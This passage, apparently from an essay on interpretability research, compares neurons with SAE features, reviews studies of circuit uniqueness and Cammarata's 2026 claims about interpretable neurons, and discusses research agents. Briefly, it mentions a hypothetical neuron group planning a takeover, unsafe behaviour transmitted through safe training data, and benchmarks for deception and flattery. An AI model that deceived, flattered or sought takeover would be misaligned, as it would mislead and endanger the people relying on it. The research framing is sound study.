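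So the result is evidence against the score, not against features. If a high score is about as likely on a random network as on a trained one, a million high scores are no better evidence than one. The choice of null model also matters a lot, because someone who had used only the control would have seen a large gap and concluded that the score was sound. Agents can run as many null models as they have compute for, but somebody has to think of the ones that might expose the problem.

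### Neurons as a rival to features

Even a sound score can't show whether another kind of unit would have done better. That requires testing both kinds on the same task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They looked for the smallest circuit that preserved this preference, assuming that a good kind of unit can explain a behaviour with few units.

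Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they overwrote every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is what remains after overwriting every unit. If the intact model prefers the correct verb by 6, the fully overwritten one by 0 and the circuit by 5.4, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but overwrites the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, since nothing outside it should be able to do the job.

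Neurons had looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices that had little to do with neurons themselves. First, earlier researchers had measured a layer's output after its last weight matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers usually ranked units by importance with integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's effect by changing its activation in small steps. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the non-linear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for each input and needs one pass through the model instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed.

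This is an example of the Duhem problem. Researchers had taken a poor result as evidence against neurons, but the result was due to where they measured and the ranking method they used. Repeating the earlier comparison on a thousand more sentences would have reinforced the mistaken conclusion.

A defender of features could question the new comparison's assumptions in the same way. The SAEs came from an existing public collection, and better ones might need fewer features. RelP helped neurons more than SAEs, and another ranking method could do the opposite. The comparison covers one grammatical rule in four sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs for each, although Arora and colleagues report that results from two Gemma models support the same conclusion. Counting units also treats one neuron as equal to one feature, even if a person can understand the feature but not the neuron. Arora and colleagues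 acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The comparison ended in roughly a tie, so it doesn't refute features, but it does weaken one reason for preferring them. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so an SAE has to do better than neurons at something to be worth using. Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new dictionary method include neurons in the comparison.

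### A contest between six shapes

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six rival shapes that numbers might form in the activations of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers read the activations at the equals sign as the models solved two-digit additions and multiplications. They tested 108 concepts, such as an operand, a carried digit or the last digit of the answer.

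The candidates included a line, a circle and a helix, on which a number climbs while its last digit goes round. Others were a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus, which combines two circles. More flexible shapes can fit almost anything, so a comparison of best fits would favour them unfairly. Kumar and colleagues instead calculated how well each shape $k$ predicts the data $X$ on average over all the ways $W$ of placing it in the activations:

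$$Z_k = \int p(X \mid W, k)\, p(W)\, dW$$

A flexible shape can produce many different patterns, so it gives each one less probability in advance. This lowers its $Z_k$ unless fitting the data requires that flexibility. A shape's $\log Z_k$ had to exceed that of a smooth curve with no repeating pattern by at least 5, which makes its $Z_k$ at least about 150 times as large.

Out of 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the data, the ribbon did best in 1,208 and the torus in 230. The circle and the plain helix, which earlier studies had reported, did best in four and two. A ribbon or a torus did best in all 338 cases with the strongest support. A ribbon becomes a helix when some of its terms are zero, so Kumar and colleagues regard their result as refining the earlier account.

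The researchers then asked whether a shape belongs to the concept under test. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the 1 might belong to the 21. They removed a list of related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. If the shape's lead over the smooth curve grew, they counted the shape as the concept's own, and otherwise as inherited. Of 1,330 cases, they counted 81 per cent as inherited, including all 30 for the last digit of a product. Only 46 cases met every criterion. The evidence for the shape also had to be strong, and overwriting the shape had to affect the model's answer. Those 46 cases came from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because the same combination could pass under several ways of preparing the data.

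The study shows that a tester can do a lot once it has a list of candidate shapes, but that the results depend heavily on the list. Kumar and colleagues say that their method validates named shapes and doesn't discover new ones. For the quantities most central to written arithmetic, the median lead in the strongly supported cases was 10,866, far above the required 5. But a large lead over a smooth curve may mean only that the smooth curve fits badly, and a seventh shape could still fit better than the ribbon. None of the candidates gives each digit its own unrelated position, as separate features would. Repeating the comparison on more layers and concepts therefore can't settle the disagreement about features and manifolds that came up with the days of the week.

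The test of whether a shape is a concept's own also depends on which related concepts it is checked against. Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts before the experiments, and a shape that passes the test could still come from a concept they left out.

### Several explanations of one network

Comparisons between rivals assume that the evidence will eventually favour one of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this. A network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check for each of the two mixed cases separately:

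| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the same answers, but an intervention should distinguish them. Suppose we take the input 0, 0 and replace only the "A or B" step with its value from the input 1, 1. That step is now 1 while "A and B" is still 0, so the output should become 1, although neither input normally gives 1. Under the other method, copying "A and not B" from 1, 1 changes nothing. Researchers make such swaps inside the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

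A perfect test score does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both in the same network. Each algorithm also matched several groups of neurons. When they started from circuits instead, they found many that computed XOR without error, and each had more than one valid interpretation. These explanations conflict because they answer the same question at the same level of detail but give different steps or place them in different parts of the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation, so the number of alternatives found here is a poor guide to the number for a language model.

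The problem gets worse as the translation between activations and the steps of an algorithm becomes more flexible. Most researchers allow only linear translations, in which each step corresponds to certain directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this limit any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activations. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible translation works like a lookup table. It pairs each pattern of activations with whatever value the algorithm should have at that step, and after a swap it supplies a pattern that gives the required output. The match then comes from the table and would hold whatever the network was computing.

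Their experiments agree with the proof. With non-linear translations, randomly initialised Pythia models matched, with 100 per cent accuracy, an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched it nearly perfectly, although they can't do the task. In another task, earlier researchers had found that the first layer was easiest to match to the algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible translations.

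Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear translations assume part of the answer to how networks represent things, while those who allow every translation can confirm whatever they like. The kind of unit partly determines which translations are allowed. Neurons allow very few, directions allow more, and curved surfaces of any shape allow more still. A flexible kind will therefore tend to pass more tests than a strict one, whether or not it is right.

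Méloux and colleagues discuss one pragmatic reply, that an explanation need only predict what the network does or let people control it. On this view, several explanations can be good at once. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it leaves unanswered which parts the network really has. Those who want a unique answer can demand stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

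Another reply draws on Sutter and colleagues' own finding that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model trained. The amount of flexibility an explanation needs therefore does reflect something about the network. As another null-model test, a researcher could fix the flexibility in advance and compare the trained network with a random one. Although Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, an algorithm that matches the trained network well and the random one badly at the same flexibility has passed a test it could have failed.

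### Which tests can agents multiply?

For each kind of test, agents can take over the repetitions, but somebody has to supply something first:

| Test | What agents can repeat | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Null models | Scores, models, layers and random seeds | A choice of what counts as having nothing to find |
| Two kinds on one task | Tasks, models and ranking methods | The rival kind and a measure that is fair to both |
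| Candidate shapes | Concepts, layers and prompts | The list of shapes and of related concepts |
| Search for a second explanation | Circuits, algorithms and locations in the network | A limit on flexibility |

Comparisons with null models are the easiest tests to scale up. Agents could apply each of the 34 SAE measures in Chanin's audit to the four comparison versions that Heap and colleagues used, without needing a new idea about what networks are made of. Agents are also well suited to taking a published circuit and searching for a different circuit or algorithm that does equally well under the same criteria. Success would be easy to check, and it would show that the criteria had not established the published explanation. However, Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try, so a failed search would rule out only the alternatives the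 agent tried.

Neither kind of work would have brought neurons back into consideration. That took someone who suspected that earlier comparisons had measured the wrong thing and had a better measurement. Once there is a rival kind of unit, agents can compare the two on hundreds of tasks, which is more informative than repeatedly testing one kind alone. If neurons succeed where SAE features fail on the same task and the same score, defenders of features can't easily blame the task or the score. They can still blame the SAE, unless it has also done well on artificial data. In the earlier calculation, ruling out each of these explanations raises $t$, so failures can lower the probability of that kind of unit further.

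Testing at scale can make a kind of unit very hard to defend if its supporters have said which part of the network it covers and how many exceptions they will accept. If they haven't, or if no rival kind does better, they can still respond to even a very large number of failures by asking for a better sparse autoencoder (SAE).

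## What did the 2026 re-examination of single neurons show?

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. Small circuits help only if people can tell what each neuron does, which most researchers doubted. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that people usually can. He had helped to create the doubts, and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on vision models and later launched OpenAI's project to label a language model's neurons automatically.

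The essay is informal, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. The blogger thezvi recorded in *I Can See Everything* that some OpenAI employees welcomed the essay as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic.

### From cats and cars to a V

A neuron in InceptionV1 became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of pictures that activate it. When he opened the grid again and asked what the pictures might all have in common, he almost immediately saw a V shape.

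The V-shape description covers cases that the cat-and-car description wouldn't have predicted. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. "V shape" may still be an incomplete description, because the neuron might respond more strongly to a cat than to an equally sharp V made of flames.

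Cammarata reports more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each of which responds to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. The unit of analysis is the same as in 2020, and only the label has changed, from a list of objects to a shape. If many labels improve in this way, the case against neurons as a kind weakens.

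### Recursive generalization

Some neurons have no single property like the V. Cammarata explains most of these by recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. His example is a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first step links two strings of letters, and the second links an abbreviation to its meaning. Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

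Superposition can also give a neuron several meanings, but those meanings are unrelated, so you can infer almost nothing about the others from one of them. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning is related to an older one. If recursive generalization is right, snapshots saved during training should also show the response to "iy" first, then "diy", then the full phrase. If the response to the phrase came first, the chain would describe a resemblance that someone noticed afterwards, not how the neuron's responses developed.

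A neuron can also seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because the examiner doesn't recognize what they have in common. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. He decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

His other main evidence is the last layer of InceptionV1, where the early studies found almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This counts against the idea that the neurons were hard to interpret because the network was too small. However, the low figure comes from the early studies, and he believes weak tools made the late layers look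 worse than they were. A fair comparison would have the same examiner judge neurons from both versions without knowing which was which.

### What the agents did

Cammarata himself saw the V, proposed recursive generalization and chose to count a neuron with a main job and a few related offshoots as having one job. AI tools helped him apply these ideas to many more neurons. He re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from OpenAI's 2023 project, with them, and in his essay he recommends using agents to test explanations on a large scale. In the technical paper that followed, agents wrote the neuron descriptions.

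After years of looking at the same pictures, a person improved on the label "cats and car fronts" by giving up on a list of objects. An agent trying to improve the label might have added foxes to the list instead, though nobody has shown that an agent couldn't have found the better label.

### Three percentages that don't compare

Three figures describe how many neurons researchers could interpret:

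| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Base | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Standard | A description predicts the activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

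In OpenAI's project, GPT-4 described each neuron from texts that activated it and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The 1.7 per cent are the roughly 5,200 neurons for which these predictions scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect. A neuron with only one meaning could have scored lower if GPT-4 wrote a poor description or made poor predictions from a good one. A neuron with two meanings could also have scored above 0.7 if its description mentioned both.

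GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a different standard or both. Sampling error explains little of the rise, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Applying the 2023 test to new descriptions of the same 500 neurons could show how much the new standard contributed.

The 90 per cent figure comes from a different model and counts a different unit than the 1.7 per cent figure, and thezvi also warns against treating the rise as a like-for-like improvement. If 90 per cent of poles have one function each, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have two such poles. Even in those neurons, the positive and negative poles may have unrelated functions, so the share of whole neurons with one function could be much lower.

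The remaining poles in Qwen3-32B are the about 7 per cent that have two related jobs and the 2 to 4 per cent that Cammarata doesn't yet understand. This breakdown has no category for unrelated jobs. A pole with two unrelated jobs would presumably count as not yet understood, so evidence for superposition would look like unfinished work.

### How far can a label stretch?

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata partly addresses this objection in the essay by treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because they are probably similar for the network. Nanda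 and Cammarata therefore disagree about whether that similarity is a fact about the network or something an observer can nearly always find.

A small example in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) shows that the answer depends partly on which concepts one starts with. The input to a handmade network is a point with coordinates $x$ and $y$, and one of its neurons detects whether $x > 0$. If the basic concepts are $x$ and $y$, this neuron has one meaning. But one can describe the same points with axes turned by 45 degrees:

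$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the basic concepts are $u$ and $v$, the neuron mixes two of them, although the network has not changed. Similarly, InceptionV1's neuron mixes two concepts if the basic concepts are objects, but detects one if they are shapes.

Some descriptions are still better than others, but for this reason a description chosen after seeing the activations is weak evidence. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball invented a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, and then explained that Italy makes them all. He wanted to show that an apparent jumble can form a coherent category for a model. His example also shows how easy it is to find a connection once the list is known, because Italy makes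 so many things that the label would fit many other lists.

An agent that is allowed to keep revising its label can do this for every neuron. It widens the label when the neuron responds to something outside it, and adds an exception when the neuron fails to respond to something inside it. Recursive generalization makes widening even easier, because each offshoot need only be related to an earlier one. "Diy" could lead to hardware shops, hardware shops to retail parks, and retail parks to traffic. Each link is reasonable, but "diy" and traffic have little to do with each other.

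Cammarata writes that "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." The V and the decoded web addresses show that this is sometimes true. But as a general rule, it would make the hypothesis immune to counterexamples, because one could always say the observer hadn't found the connection yet.

A stricter standard covers what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

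This evidence comes from outside Goodfire, but it supports a narrower claim. A neuron that promotes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would still pass the test, because it never contributes both at once. Nanda's objection could also still apply to the John neuron, which has one function if we count the word it produces but at least two if we count the facts it helps recall.

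### A blind prediction test

Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, objected that many examples are no substitute for rigorous evaluation. The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Its authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire. The paper reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

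*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each word. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This result doesn't directly check the essay's figure of 90 per cent, which came from a different model. The researchers also traced the small circuits in which a neuron acts and grouped similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode.

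Agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues ran four kinds of test to see whether a description helped identify texts that activate the neuron, tell the neuron's modes apart, predict its activations, and produce new texts that activate it. They also compared neurons with random directions as a null model.

This is much better evidence than a collection of examples, but it mainly concerns strong activations on a particular body of text. testingthewaters points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations. Error could rise sharply on a few rare texts even if the average rises by only 2.9 per cent. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes that anyone who reads neurons directly should declare which texts or images the reading covers and how fine a difference it can detect.

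An example in the technical paper shows why new predictions matter. A neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado". An agent could report two modes, or it could widen the label to "words ending in 'ado'" and report one. The wider label is worth having only if the neuron also responds to words such as "avocado". A blind test could apply this principle to a whole sample:

1. Researchers choose poles at random. They declare which texts they will use and how strong an activation must be to count.
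2. An agent investigates each pole with any tools it likes, but the researchers hold back one group of the texts that activate it. The agent writes a short label and can't change it afterwards.
3. A second agent, which has never seen the activations, uses the label to predict which of a fresh set of texts will activate the pole. These include the group that the first agent didn't see.
4. Both agents do the same for fake poles. For each text, a fake pole returns the higher of two unrelated poles' activations.

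The fresh texts should contain active and inactive cases in their natural proportions. Otherwise a label that is far too broad can do well. Suppose that a pole responds to 50 out of 1,000 texts, and compare three labels on all 1,000 and on a balanced set of 50 active and 50 inactive ones:

| Label | Texts it covers | Of these, active | F1 on all 1,000 | Accuracy on balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
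| "diy" | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 80% |
| "iy", "diy" or "do it yourself" | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Informal expressions and instructions | 400 | 50 | 0.22 | 82% |

The vague third label scores higher than the accurate but incomplete first label on the balanced set, but it scores by far the worst on the full set of 1,000 texts because it produces 350 false alarms.

A good F1 still doesn't show that a pole has one job, because a label can list several, so the first agent sees only some of the groups. If it saw only the animals that activate the cat-and-car neuron and answered "V shapes", the second agent could correctly predict the pool tables, and the neuron could count as having one job. An agent that saw only texts with "iy" would have no reason to predict "do it yourself", so that neuron would count as having several related jobs. Cammarata could fairly object that recursive generalization doesn't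 imply a single property. In that case, his 90 per cent measures how many poles have related meanings, which is a weaker claim than that they each have one meaning.

The fake poles measure how readily an agent finds one job where there are two. If an agent recognises 97 per cent of true single-job poles and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of fake ones, an observed 90 per cent implies a true share of

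$$\frac{0.90 - f}{0.97 - f}$$

The headline figure means little until someone measures $f$, the share of fake poles the agent accepts. If $f$ is 10 per cent, the true share is 92 per cent. The true share falls to 81 per cent if $f$ is 60 per cent, and to 42 per cent if $f$ is 85 per cent.

### From single neurons to groups

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton raised a different objection. He said researchers also have to connect neurons into circuits, because even perfect labels for single neurons wouldn't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda has a related worry that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

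Cammarata replies that understanding compounds. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts they care about. He calls the strongest version of this claim, that such compounding is most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. The evidence for small circuits is firmer. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons that represent an intermediate step, such as the state when a model goes from a city to its state's capital, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

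In a similar demonstration from the essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers remove a group of 18 neurons, it answers "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. The group clearly affects the answer, but the model might need only a few of its neurons, or a different group might serve the same function.

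Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this on smaller models with neurons he selected himself, so his results don't confirm or refute Goodfire's. He used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?". To answer, the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first-step question, whose answer is Simba. He measured the model's preference as

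$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Scar}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Simba})$$

where a logit is the score that a model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. The preference flips when $m$ falls below zero. Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, few enough for Yavuz to test every one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
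| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped separately by subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. Whether separate subsets exist seems to depend on the model's confidence. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers $m$ by 1. If $m$ starts at 4, any five neurons flip the preference, so the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 7, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must overlap. In Yavuz's results, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a starting value below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher value. He chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

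The groups were fairly specific to their questions. The ranking of the subsets stayed almost the same when he rephrased a question, but the groups had much weaker effects on other questions. But part of the effect was general disruption, because activations from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the correct answer.

His other experiment shows that the usual comparison with random neurons can mislead. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and found 12 neurons whose removal lowered its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, and the chosen neurons also mattered on new questions, so they seemed to be involved in knowing capitals. But when he replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons sent nearly the same signal every time, and although the model depended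 on that signal, there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital. Agents could add this control to every test of a neuron group with little extra work.

In a second study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million texts through Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, they estimated which neurons most influenced the next word. They then used an algorithm to find groups of neurons that were often influential together across texts. The authors all work at Goodfire (one is also at Imperial College London), so this isn't an independent check of Cammarata's claims.

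The researchers tested the groups on another ten million texts. A group had to be necessary, meaning that removing it substantially changed the model's prediction. It also had to be sufficient, meaning that the prediction survived when the researchers removed the other neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are almost always active. A third test checked that those layers mattered for the prediction, because a group in an irrelevant layer would otherwise pass the sufficiency test automatically.

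One group consists of six neurons in six layers, and it makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed most predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the always-active ones, gave a median of 0.053. Shilov and colleagues then tried every subset of the six on 100 texts. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference because the others made up for it, which they compare to redundant voting. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups work differently. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

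At least one group of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of the new texts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Passing means that the group accounts for what at least one layer contributes to the prediction, which is far from fully explaining the prediction. The share falls to 8.7 per cent for explanations that cover at least four layers and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Many of the groups handle simple things such as common phrases, which made up 42.3 per cent when a language model sorted the groups into types. Retrieval and computation made up only 3.7 per cent.

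The result supports neurons as a unit of analysis for some behaviour, including addition and multiplication, but it is far from settling whether small groups of neurons explain most of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each text, so they would miss any group that works across several words. Their algorithm also put each neuron in only one group at a time, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

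## Where does the work still depend on human concepts?

Cammarata's re-examination of neurons relied on his own ideas, such as the V shape. Mechanist leaves more of the thinking to agents. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system in which a user names a topic, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 form hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and revise. The agents draw on a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work, another of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and a library of 32 existing methods with code and instructions. Wang and colleagues report four case studies:

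| Case study | Main result | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe habits that pass through safe training data | A model trained only on the safe answers of an unsafe model gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of laboratory questions, up from 20.3 per cent | None, since the study measured only behaviour |
| Facts and beliefs | Different attention heads matter for stating a fact and for reporting someone's false belief | Attention heads |
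| Better answers about beliefs | Amplifying those heads raised accuracy by 3.5 to 15.3 percentage points | The same attention heads |
| DNA design | Steering a DNA model with one feature raised the predicted share of spiral structure in the resulting proteins from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent | A feature from an existing SAE |

The results seem to be new, but none involves a new kind of unit. Nobody asked Mechanist to propose one, so the case studies don't show whether it could have. They do help show where human concepts enter the work.

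### Noticing that a unit fails

In the belief study, the agents told a small language model, Pythia-1B, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. They then asked either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. Removing one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Removing three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21.

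In two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the facts depended on a set of 25 heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism becomes more distributed as models grow. The attention head may instead be the wrong unit for this behaviour, as it was for the mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues found spread across several heads.

Mechanist's rule for judging the heads could not lead to the conclusion that heads are the wrong thing to look for, because every possible verdict is about which heads matter. A set of heads passes if removing it lowers accuracy on the target task by at least 0.30, does clearly more damage than removing random heads, and leaves other abilities almost intact. Mechanist reports any other set as partially localized or not localized.

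An agent can also reject a whole kind because a few instances of it failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried six approaches, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original submission, objected that a few failed signals can't show that the model's internals contain no useful ones.

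Researchers could give an agent a rule against either mistake, but they would first have to decide how many and what sort of failures should count against a kind.

Agents notice some things that their users would miss. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which seems to behave differently when it reads TAA, TAG or TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see three arbitrary strings, while an agent recognises the codes that mark the end of a protein. The concept is still human, but the agent learned it in training, so work that depends on human concepts doesn't always need a person present to supply them.

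### Deciding what counts as the same thing

To count successes and failures, researchers need to know when two descriptions, or two units, are the same. *DECODE* (2026) reports that experts judging feature labels without a correct answer to check against handled this by looking for groups of explanations that agreed. For clear features, agreement was enough for them to reach a judgment. For ambiguous features, it led them away from their first hypotheses, which may have corrected them or anchored them to the majority view.

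Someone decides a borderline case once, in isolation, and automatic labelling applies that decision to the full set of features. If a wrong decision affects 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072 features, it produces about 2,600 wrong labels. *DECODE* recommends sending borderline cases to several experts and recording their decisions in a shared codebook, as social scientists do when they sort interviews into categories.

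The choice of kind can also affect what counts as the same. Suppose that a network represents a concept as a circle in a plane, and that an agent finds exactly the right plane but describes it with axes turned by 45 degrees. A score designed for features compares one direction with another, and each of the agent's axes has a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest true axis. A score designed for planes compares all the axes together:

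$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}(a_i \cdot d_j)^2 = \frac{1}{2}(0.5+0.5+0.5+0.5) = 1$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agent's axes and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the true axes, all of length 1. The same answer gets a mediocre first score and a perfect second score. An agent that found a better kind of unit could therefore lose marks on a benchmark designed for the old kind.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about using agents to check other agents' research, Chenhao Tan (2025) said that human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. It could mean that the method works on other tasks, that the result holds in other models, or that the general idea applies in similar contexts. An agent can test any of these, but the tests don't determine which one matters.

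### Choosing the metric

Agents have done very well without expert guidance on a task for which humans had already chosen the metric. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods that make other models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattering agreement. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

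$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

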